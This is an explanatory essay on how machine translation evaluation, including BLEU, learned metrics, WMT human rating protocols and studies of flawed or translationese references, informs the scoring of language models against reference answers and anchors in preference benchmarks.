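# What Machine Translation Evaluation Teaches About Scoring AI Models Against Reference Outputs

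## What is a reference, and what does it do in a preference benchmark?

A reference is a text that a person or a model writes in advance so that an evaluator can score system outputs against it. Machine translation researchers have used references since the early 2000s. A professional translates a test document once, and evaluators then score each system's translation against that version. Many benchmarks for aligned language models (models trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences) also store one answer per prompt. In a preference benchmark, a judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and the stored answer is often one of the two.

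In both fields, a task can have many good answers, so a program can't simply mark outputs right or wrong as it can with a sum. A sentence has many sound translations that differ in vocabulary and word order. *HREF*, a benchmark of instruction following (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the example "Write a poem about tacos", which has more good answers than anyone could list. People can still tell better outputs from worse ones, but comparing them takes time. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the average comparison took an expert more than an hour. A reference moves part of that labour to the start, because someone writes it once and it can then be used to evaluate every system.

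A reference may come from a person, from software, or from both. The 2026 test files from WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, label references as human, post-edited (a person corrected machine output) or "pseudo" (software generated it).

### Three uses of a reference

A reference can serve as a text that outputs should resemble. The evaluator gives higher scores to outputs that overlap with it more. BLEU, the best-known metric in machine translation, works this way.

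A reference can also be an opponent to beat. GDPval's graders compare a model's deliverable with one made by a professional in the same occupation. The opponent can also be another model. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat-style instructions, compares each answer with one from an OpenAI model, which was text-davinci-003 in the benchmark's first version and GPT-4 Turbo in its second. When a benchmark compares every model with the same opponent, that opponent is its anchor. AlpacaEval's documentation calls its anchor the "reference model", but answers earn no credit for resembling the anchor's.

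Finally, a reference can help a judge assess other outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 as judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it two models' answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, and showing it a reference solution cut them to 3. GPT-4 had written that solution itself, in a separate call, without seeing the two answers. Twenty judgments are few, but the gap is wide, probably because the candidates' mistakes had been misleading a judge that could often solve the problem on its own.

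The distinction matters because the same flaw has different effects in each role. Suppose a reference contains a wrong date. If outputs must resemble the reference, a system that gives the right date loses credit. If outputs must beat it, the error makes it easier to beat, and every system's score may rise. If a judge consults it, the judge may mark the right date as an error. A finding about one role is therefore only a hypothesis about the other two. A single text can also fill more than one role. For example, WMT has long used human translations to compute automatic scores, and its annotators also rate those translations alongside the machines' translations.

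### BLEU, step by step

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It is a similarity metric, an automatic score for how closely an output resembles a reference, and it rests on counting n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so an output cannot gain by repeating a common word. With $c_{\text{out}}(g)$ and $c_{\text{ref}}(g)$ for the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the output and the reference, the clipped precision is

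$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(c_{\text{out}}(g),\,c_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}c_{\text{out}}(g)}$$

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP. Without the penalty a system could output only the few words it was sure of and score very well. With $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for that of the reference,

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

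Suppose the reference is "the minister will meet the press on Monday morning" and the output is "the minister will meet the press the Monday". The output has "the" three times but the reference has it only twice, so one of the three gets no credit.

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Clipped matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 words | 6 | 4 | 4/6 |
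| 4 words | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |

The four precisions multiply to 1/4, whose fourth root is 0.707. The output is one word shorter than the reference, which gives a penalty of $e^{1-9/8}$, or 0.882. The score is 0.707 × 0.882 = 0.62, or 62 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

A second output, "on Monday morning the minister will speak to journalists", is grammatical and may be just as faithful a translation as the reference. It matches the reference on six of its nine words, four of its eight two-word runs, two of its seven three-word runs, and none of its four-word runs. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so this sentence scores 0, while the broken one scored 62.

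The example is harsher than ordinary practice. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up matches and totals over all sentences before dividing, and it can accept several references per sentence, which leaves more room for legitimate variation. Later similarity metrics are also less strict about matching. For example, chrF compares runs of characters, so a different word ending lowers the score less. All of these metrics still score outputs by their closeness to particular wordings, so they reflect quality only to the extent that good outputs tend to look like the reference.

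### Learned metrics and LLM judges

A learned metric, such as COMET, is a neural model trained to predict the rating a person would give a translation. Its input is usually the source, the output and the reference, but some learned metrics, called reference-free metrics, use only the source and the output. The training ratings come largely from WMT, which shares its annotations from earlier years with anyone building a metric.

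The older metrics never suited chat. Zheng and colleagues judged BLEU and ROUGE, a related overlap score from research on summaries, ineffective for open-ended questions, most of which had no reference answer. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), which compares evaluation practice in the two fields, adds that chat lacked the decades of metrics research that translation had. Developers turned instead to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate an output or choose the better of two. This practice has since spread to translation. The baselines that WMT planned for its 2026 task on automatic evaluation include general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash alongside BLEU, chrF and a 2022 version of COMET.

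An LLM judge can grade answers singly or in pairs. Zheng and colleagues expected single grades to shift when the judge model changes, and pairwise comparisons to reveal finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs per prompt, while comparing each model with an anchor takes only 20 comparisons, which is much of the anchor's appeal. In plain pairwise judging, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes it, the judge sees only the instruction and the two answers. A reference-guided judge also sees a reference answer.

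### The win rate and its ties

A preference benchmark condenses its verdicts into a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's output to its opponent's. The definition is complete only once it covers ties. With $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses,

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{W+\lambda T}{W+T+L}$$

where $\lambda$ is the credit for a tie. Benchmarks published in 2026 use all three of the obvious values. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares research agents by their task scores, sets it at 0, so that a tie counts as a win for neither side. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) gives each side half a win. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares AI deliverables with an expert's, follows GDPval and counts a tie as a full success. Some studies take another course and drop ties from the total altogether.

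| Treatment of ties | 40 wins, 20 ties, 40 losses | 50 wins, 30 ties, 20 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 40% | 50% |
| Ties as half | 50% | 65% |
| Wins or ties | 60% | 80% |
| Ties dropped | 50% | 71% |

The left-hand result is even. Each contestant scores 40% if only wins count and 60% if ties count as wins. A score of 50% therefore means an even contest only when ties count half or are dropped. When ties count as wins, two equal contestants each score 50% plus half the share of ties, and a model can score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. *Joules-to-GDP* defends its rule as conservative about partial credit. That is fair for losing outputs, which earn nothing, but the rule gives ties the most credit possible, counting each one as a win and awarding it the full dollar value of the task.

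How much the choice matters depends on how many ties there are. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* compares numerical scores to three decimals and finds 4 ties among 168 pairs on one benchmark and 6 among 189 on another, so its strict rule barely affects the result. Judges of prose tie more often, and the way comparisons are run can create ties. Because LLM judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. They recorded a win only if the same answer won twice, and counted a split verdict as a tie. In a deliberately hard test, which used two similar GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time. In many of the other comparisons, GPT-4 would have picked a different winner each time, and the procedure would have recorded a tie.

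The definition should also include the opponent. An anchored benchmark reports the win rate against one opponent. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* averages the win rate over all the other entries, which include a human reference on one of its benchmarks. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength such that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths.

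### WMT and its human ratings

Most of what translation researchers know about references comes from WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference ten years later. Each year it sets shared tasks in which teams translate or score the same unseen texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 language pairs, half of them with human evaluation, and 60 systems, 36 submitted by participants and 24 collected by the organisers. The organisers gather recent texts originally written in the source language and have people translate them. They avoid translated sources because these contain translationese, traces of another language such as copied word order, which can distort the evaluation.

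In machine translation evaluation, human judgment takes precedence over automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used automatic metrics, warned that the official human ranking would supersede it. WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026.

WMT has changed how it collects human judgments several times. According to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*, an online guide, WMT's first raters gave separate five-point scores for adequacy (how well the translation preserves the meaning) and fluency. From 2007 to 2016 the official method was relative ranking, in which people ranked several systems' translations of the same sentence. A ranking shows which translation is better, but not whether any of them is good. In 2017 WMT made direct assessment the official method, in which a rater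 gives each translation its own score. In one variant the rater sees the output next to a reference but doesn't see the source, so human judges of translation were using references well before LLM judges did.

A single number does not show where a translation went wrong. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained annotators mark each faulty stretch of text, classify the error and grade its severity, and the weighted errors determine the score. WMT's archive holds MQM ratings from 2020 onwards. Error span annotation (ESA), introduced in 2024, is a cheaper compromise in which annotators mark minor and major errors without classifying them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In 2025 WMT used MQM for two of the language pairs with human evaluation and ESA for the rest.

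The newest protocol puts translations side by side again. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators annotate English-to-Japanese output from nine systems and one human translator, with one to four versions on each screen. Three versions worked best, with the average time per segment falling from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and different annotators' scores lying closer together. WMT adopted the three-version screen for 2026. The overview paper of that year's general task is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the programme reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

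### How researchers test a metric

An automatic score is useful only if it puts systems in roughly the order that people would. Checking this is meta-evaluation, and its usual instrument is a rank correlation. Kendall's tau takes every pair of systems, counts the pairs that two rankings order the same way, subtracts those they order oppositely, and divides by the number of pairs. (A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties.)

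Suppose people rate four systems A 86, B 82, C 79 and D 61, while a metric gives them 31, 34, 29 and 22. The metric orders five of the six pairs as people do but reverses A and B, which puts the wrong system first. Tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if the metric had reversed only C and D, though that error would affect only the bottom two places. Someone choosing the best system therefore can't tell from tau alone whether the metric ranks that system first.

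The same calculation can compare human evaluation protocols. Zouhar and colleagues publish average scores for their ten translations under each screen layout. When raters see three translations per screen instead of one, four of the 45 pairs change order, which gives a tau of 0.82. Two of those four pairs include the human translation, which rises from fifth place to third. The human ranking that researchers use to test a metric therefore also varies somewhat with the screen layout, including where it places the human reference.

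Preference benchmarks are themselves evaluated, usually against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that correcting for the length of answers raised the benchmark's Spearman rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Such figures depend on how far apart the models are in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of votes when two models were close in strength and on nearly all when they were far apart. A judge tested on models ranging from weak to excellent therefore looks more reliable than it is at comparing the best ones. Agreement also depends on whether ties are included. On the first turn of the conversations in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66% of votes with ties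 and 85% without them, while two human experts agreed on 63% and 81%.

### How translation differs from an open-ended request

A translation can be checked against its source. An annotator who reads both can point to an omitted clause or a wrong number, and another annotator can confirm it. Annotators using MQM or ESA can therefore mark errors, and a reference-free metric can compare the translation with the source. A request for a poem provides no text to check the poem against. Much of professional work can be checked, but even there the graders in Patwardhan and colleagues often weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness.

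Rates of human agreement show this effect. Lyu and colleagues collected four human preferences for each of 1,752 pairs of answers and measured how well one annotator's choice matched the majority of the other three. Agreement was 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data, where random choice would score 50.0%, and 62.6% for brainstorming, where it would score 46.3%. This suggests that people share standards for brainstorming, but weaker ones than for numerical reasoning. No reference or judge can agree with "the human view" much more closely than people agree with each other.

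A grader can check some chat requests, such as extracting facts from a supplied passage, as strictly as any translation. Translation can also involve taste. A literary translation leaves much to it, and the top band of the contrastive ESA scale requires "perfectly natural" wording as well as a complete transfer of meaning. Lessons from translation about errors of fact and meaning should apply best to chat requests that a grader can check strictly.

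Translation evaluation also reports absolute scores, whereas Zouhar and colleagues observe that comparison dominates elsewhere because nobody has established protocols for absolute scoring. On the ESA scale, a score of 80 means that the translation conveys nearly all of the meaning and needs light proofreading. A win rate of 80% is meaningless without knowing the opponent, and it can come from comparing poor answers as easily as good ones.

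## How much does the quality of the reference change the ranking?

A poor reference can lower every system's score and still leave the ranking correct. The ranking becomes less accurate when the reference lowers some systems' scores more than others. Translation researchers can tell these effects apart with little extra work by scoring the same outputs again with a different reference and comparing each ranking with the one from human raters.

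### New references for an old test

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, did this for WMT's 2019 test of English-to-German news translation. WMT had already collected a reference translation for each of the 1,997 sentences and human ratings for the 22 systems. They bought a second translation from a professional service, where ten linguists split the work and used no machine translation or other software aids. Different linguists at the same service then paraphrased both the new translation and WMT's reference. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrasers changed too little to move the scores much, so the final instructions were to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

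One headline in the test reads "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation keeps that order. One paraphraser reversed it, writing in German that the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin.

Raters scored from 0 to 100 how adequately each version expressed the source, with three ratings per sentence. The researchers also built composite references by taking the best-rated version of each sentence. They then computed BLEU for all 22 systems against each reference and compared the results with WMT's human ranking.

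| Reference | Adequacy | Kendall's tau, BLEU against people |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Additional translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the additional translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated of the two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated of the two paraphrases | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 |

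The 22 systems make 231 pairs, so BLEU ordered roughly 32 pairs wrongly with WMT's own reference, 28 with the additional translation and 24 with the paraphrase of WMT's. Picking the better of the two ordinary translations for each sentence raised tau to 0.78, so adequacy did help among those translations. But the paraphrase of WMT's translation did as well as the composite that raters scored at 95.3, even though they rated the paraphrase below both ordinary translations.

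A lower adequacy rating may not mean a worse translation, though. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters underrated the paraphrases because a sentence is easier to assess when its word order follows the source. Some of the differences in tau are also tiny, such as the 0.01 between the additional translation and its paraphrase, which amounts to ranking about one pair of systems differently.

The effect is clearer among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's system first. With WMT's reference, its BLEU score was 43.6, which placed it sixth among the seven systems that people rated highest. The top score, 46.0, went to a system that people had ranked fourth. With the paraphrased reference, Facebook's system came first with 15.1, and the other six followed in the human order, apart from two ties.

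Paraphrasing WMT's reference also raised tau for other metrics, from 0.74 to 0.78 for chrF and from 0.78 to 0.84 for YiSi-1, which uses a neural network to compare word meanings. It made no difference for TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. On the 2018 test set, paraphrasing the reference raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

### Translationese on both sides

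The researchers also picked three systems that they expected BLEU to misjudge. The plainest learned only from English sentences paired with German translations. Another added automatic post-editing, in which a second model rewrites the output into more natural German. The third used back-translation. Its developers machine-translated text originally written in German into English and added the pairs to the training data, so the system learned from natural German.

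| Scored by | Sentence pairs only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, WMT's translation | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of it | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| BLEU, best-rated of all four | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 |

With WMT's reference, BLEU ranked the worst system first. It ordered only one of the three pairs correctly, which gives a tau of −0.33, and it scored the plain system 4.8 points above the post-edited one. With the paraphrase, BLEU ranked all three systems in the same order as the human ratings, though by margins of only 0.2 points. Three systems have only six possible orders, so this result would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the larger test. With the composite reference, which had an adequacy of 95.3, BLEU still ranked the post-edited system last, so choosing more accurate sentences had not removed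 the bias.

The bias comes from translationese. Human translators tend to translate phrase by phrase and keep the order of the source. Systems that learn from such translations do the same, so their output shares word order and stock phrases with the reference for reasons unrelated to quality. BLEU rewards these matches, so a system that writes more natural German, with fewer matches, scores lower even though its translations are better.

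Freitag and colleagues found signs of this in the texts. They aligned each source word with its translation and measured how far apart their positions were. The average was 5.17 positions in WMT's reference and 5.27 in the additional translation, but 6.43 and 6.88 in the paraphrases. They also listed the four-token sequences that Facebook's output shared most often with each kind of reference. With ordinary translations, the most common match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most common matches were specific content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

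So a reference that gives low scores can be the better one for ranking. A laboratory choosing between training methods by ordinary BLEU would have rejected both improvements to the plain system. The researchers say earlier work may have discarded good methods this way.

### Do more references help?

*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) attributes unreliable evaluation partly to a shortage of references, noting that WMT supplied only one English reference per Chinese sentence in 2022. In the German test, however, extra references did not improve BLEU. The two ordinary translations together gave a tau of 0.75, slightly below the additional translation alone. The two paraphrases together gave 0.79, the same as the better one, and all four references gave 0.75. Two translators who both write translationese offer little variety, and paraphrases add few new matches to the pool, so the ordinary translations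 still dominate the score.

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that using more references helped. They used part of WMT's 2020 English-to-Czech news test and four sets of reference translations. Two sets came from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from translation scholars who aimed for the best possible translation. They tested whether metrics ranked translations of the same sentence in the same order as people did, and measured the agreement with tau. Across six metrics, tau averaged 0.129 and 0.141 with the standard agencies' references, 0.154 with the high-quality agency's and 0.147 with the scholars'. Scoring each output against all four references and averaging the results raised tau to 0.166. Gains continued up to about seven references.

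A single reference is unreliable for scoring a single sentence, as one example shows. Zouhar and Bojar scored a Czech translation of a headline about three Scottish students against thirteen references, all of them good translations. BLEU scores ranged from 10 to 100, and COMET scores, which use a different scale, ranged from 78 to 131.

These results are probably compatible. The wording of a single reference adds noise to a sentence's score, and a second or third reference reduces that noise. Averaging over 2,000 sentences also reduces it, so extra references help less when ranking whole systems. Similarly, earlier work by Bojar, which Zouhar and Bojar cite, found that one reference for each of 3,000 sentences worked about as well as six or seven references for each of 100 to 200 sentences. Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that all the references share.

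The same reasoning may explain why the scholars' translations did not come first. The scholars had restructured sentences to avoid translationese, much as the German paraphrasers did. Restructuring makes matches with a given sentence more erratic, even if it makes the comparison between systems fairer. Zouhar and Bojar, who had too little data to rank systems, offer the related explanation that the outputs still contained translationese. They expect the scholars' references to work better for more fluent systems. The gap is small in any case, and the choice of reference barely affected the 2022 version of COMET, with taus between 0.189 and 0.195.

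Their weakest reference was also flawed because it consisted largely of corrected output from one of the competing systems. Under a similarity metric, that system gets matches that its rivals can't. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, call machine-translated references a notorious problem. They compared two versions of one metric and found that training on human ratings made it more robust to such references. That may partly explain why COMET moved so little.

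### A reference full of mistakes

Translationese can bias a test even when every reference sentence is correct, but the Chinese-to-English reference at WMT 2023 contained many errors. In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023), professional translators marked errors in the translations under MQM, which usually gives 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The human reference averaged 4.83 points per segment, against 2.10 for the best system, and ranked 12th of 16. The organisers suspected the annotation at first, but when they checked it, they confirmed that the errors were in the reference, which one professional had translated throughout.

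Comparing COMET with CometKiwi, a reference-free metric trained on the same data, shows how much damage this did. In English-to-German, where the human reference was the best translation of all, COMET's scores for systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.990 with the human scores, and CometKiwi's had 0.946. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line.) In Chinese-to-English, COMET's correlation fell to 0.898, while CometKiwi's rose to 0.963. BLEU's fell from 0.917 to 0.734. The language pairs differ in other ways too, but the reference is the most likely cause of the drops, since CometKiwi doesn't use it and its correlation didn't fall.

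The organisers then built a substitute reference by taking, for each segment, the translation with the lowest error score, whether it came from a system or the original reference. This brought the average error score down to 0.66 points. Every reference-based metric agreed better with human judgements when it used the substitute, both on single segments and on whole systems. In English-to-German, a substitute made the same way had almost no effect on segments and a mixed effect on systems.

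That comparison is partly circular, and the organisers themselves warn of cherry-picking. Whenever the substitute takes a segment from a competing system, that system's output matches the reference perfectly on a segment where annotators had rated it best. The human ratings therefore affect the metric's scores through the reference. In Chinese-to-English, 968 of the 1,177 segments (82%) came from machine output. In English-to-German, 217 of 460 did (47%), so the circularity was weaker. Some of the improvement surely came from removing errors, but the experiment can't show how much.

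### Planting errors one kind at a time

A real reference contains many kinds of error at once. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, separated them by deliberately corrupting good references. They took 705 English segments with human post-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and created seven corrupted versions of each reference. They tested eight metrics, but three don't use a reference, so their scores could not change. For the other five, they counted how often an unchanged output scored higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one, which should almost never happen with a sound metric.

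| Change to the reference | chrF | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Stretches left in English | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole text in another language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring segment put in its place | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added to it | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped for other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

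The researchers also ranked nine translation systems with each set of references. Five of the seven corruptions reversed the order of at most two of the 36 pairs of systems, although some cut scores heavily. Typing errors, for instance, lowered the average chrF score by about 20 points. The ranking barely changed because all the systems' scores fell by similar amounts.

When the references were in the wrong language, the learned metrics reversed three or four pairs, while chrF reversed at most one. XCOMET and MetricX are built on multilingual models, and Kim and colleagues think this makes them too tolerant of text in an unrelated language. Swapped names caused the largest changes, reversing six to eight pairs under chrF, depending on the language, two or three under XCOMET, and one to three under MetricX.

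Wrong names occur in real references. In the three sets of WMT annotations that list them separately, they make up between 2.6% and 14.7% of reference errors, and an affected segment usually contains one. Single errors may also be the hardest to catch. In the references with the fewest swapped names, XCOMET's score rose in 38% of segments and MetricX's in 30%.

The chrF result needs caution, however, because the average score rose by 43 points after the swap. Replacing a name should remove a few matching characters and lower the score slightly, so the swapped references probably differed from the clean ones in other ways. In an example that Kim and colleagues print, the clean German sentence describes a battery that runs for about four hours, and the swapped version rewords nearly all of it. Part of the chrF result may therefore come from new wording, as in the German paraphrases. The average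 scores of XCOMET and MetricX did fall after the swap, as they should, but their reversals came from the same texts. This makes the figure of 8 pairs in 36 a poor estimate of what wrong names alone would do.

Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors. WMT's 2024 English-to-German test has two human translations, so they scored one against the other, using only the 288 segments in which the scored translation had no marked error. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the reference was also clean and 52.2 where it was flawed. The second group also scored lower on a reference-free metric, which suggests that those segments were harder, so this test can't show how much of the drop the flawed references caused.

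### Summaries as the text to beat

Preference evaluation has also had trouble with poor references, and the best-documented cases are in summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an early demonstration of training a language model on human preferences, used posts from Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers kept posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces) long, then asked hired labelers whether they preferred a model's summary or the original poster's.

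A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, won 43%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a simpler way to train on preferences, also measured win rates against the TL;DR summaries.

The Reddit authors' summaries were a modest standard. Labelers gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 23% of them, compared with 45% of the summaries from the larger model trained on preferences. The authors also wrote for people who had the post in front of them, whereas the labelers judged how well a summary would serve someone who could read only the summary.

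Stiennon and colleagues avoided news articles for their main test, mostly because programs that copied sentences already did very well on them. The standard collection, CNN/DM, took its references from the bullet points that CNN and the *Daily Mail* print with their articles. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to those bullet points, so a program could beat the human reference by copying those sentences, without any ability to summarize.

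In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in two news collections, CNN/DM and XSUM. XSUM uses the bold opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and removes it from the article, so a fact that appears only in that sentence looks invented. Annotators judged just 37% of XSUM's references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model. Imitating the references also made the model less faithful. When the researchers put five XSUM references in its prompt as examples, the share of faithful summaries fell to 77%.

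They then paid freelance writers $4 an article for summaries of about 50 words. The table averages the two collections. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that annotators judged faithful, and the other scores run from 1 to 5.

| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

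The model looks far better than people when compared with the original references, but about equal when compared with the freelancers. In a direct comparison, annotators preferred the model and the freelancers equally often overall. The model has long been obsolete, but the change in its standing relative to people came entirely from hiring better human writers.

Better references also improved a similarity metric. With XSUM's original references, systems' scores on the overlap metric ROUGE-L correlated negatively with their faithfulness (tau of −0.27). With the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation became positive. This resembles the translation results, in that systems had gained credit for copying the habits of a bad reference.

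Even within summarization, then, a win rate over "human summaries" has no fixed meaning, because human summaries vary in quality. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), InstructGPT won only 35% of comparisons with human summaries, and the best of the other models won 51%. The models and judges differed from those in Stiennon and colleagues' study, so we can't isolate the effect of the human writers from these figures.

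### Which flaws carry over to an opponent?

If an opponent is weak in every respect, win rates rise but the order stays the same, so someone who only wants to know which model is best loses little. In a Bradley–Terry model, three contestants with strengths of 1, 2 and 4 would win 33%, 50% and 67% of comparisons with an opponent of strength 2. Against an opponent of strength 1, they would win 50%, 67% and 80%.

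Translationese, the most damaging flaw in the German test, should have the opposite effect when the reference is used as an opponent. Under a similarity metric, an output scores higher for sharing the reference's unnatural phrasing. A judge who prefers natural German will instead mark the reference down for that phrasing, which helps the systems that write more naturally. Making the reference from a competitor's output raises that competitor's similarity score, but when the reference is an opponent, the two are so alike that many comparisons become near-ties. If a tie counts as half a win, this pulls the competitor's win rate towards 50%, which helps a weak system and hurts a strong one.

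A factual error, such as an invented name, counts against the opponent only if the judge notices it, and a judge without access to the facts often can't. The failures that Kim and colleagues found in translation metrics therefore don't show how an LLM judge would treat the same mistakes in an opponent's answer.

An opponent can change the ranking of models when it is much weaker on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts test facts and half test style, and model A is better on facts while model B is better on style. The win rates below are invented.

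| Opponent | Model | Fact prompts | Style prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | A | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Sound throughout | B | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Very poor on facts | A | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Very poor on facts | B | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |

Neither model has changed, but B now leads. Almost any answer beats the poor opponent on the factual prompts, so they no longer separate the models much, and the style prompts decide the ranking. An average quality rating for the reference would not reveal this, so a benchmark's designers would have to check its quality on each kind of prompt.

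In Stiennon and colleagues' study, summary length also helped some models more than others, though the effect was milder. Their preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered those models' win rates against the Reddit authors by about 5 points. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences and the same-sized model trained by imitation. The models' order stayed the same after the correction. The brevity of the Reddit authors' summaries is only one possible cause, because the labelers might have favoured longer summaries against any opponent.

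## Why did translation metrics stop agreeing with human judges as systems improved?

Metric scores are most likely to agree with human ratings when the systems being compared differ widely in quality. The best systems in a competition are usually close together, so their differences are harder to detect and the metric's correlation with human ratings falls. This can lead people to pick the wrong system even if the metric measures quality as well as it did before. Better systems also make different mistakes. Similarity metrics such as BLEU miss many of these, so they become worse measures of quality as systems improve.

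### Systems of different kinds

When Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, they reported that its scores for five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with human judgments. NIST, the US standards agency, then compared BLEU's rankings with human ratings in a yearly evaluation. In 2005 the two differed widely for one Arabic-to-English entry. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn explained the discrepancy in 2006 in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*.

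Human raters ranked that entry first of seven, and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems that had learned from the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings among those six ($R^2$ = 0.87), but 14% when the edited entry was included.

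In the reference translation of one test sentence, Kharazi, an Iranian minister, would "boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The edited entry used "will not attend" and "interfering". The system that BLEU ranked second failed to convey that Kharazi would stay away. Yet the two versions matched the references about equally often. The edited version matched on 24 single words and 12 four-word runs, and the other on 27 and 10. Two judges rated the edited version 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, and the other 3 and 2.

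Callison-Burch and colleagues then looked for the same problem in systems whose output no human had edited. They compared Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, with statistical systems trained on European Parliament debates. They trained one of these on only 1/64 of the data, which left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The researchers still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system and for comparing similar systems.

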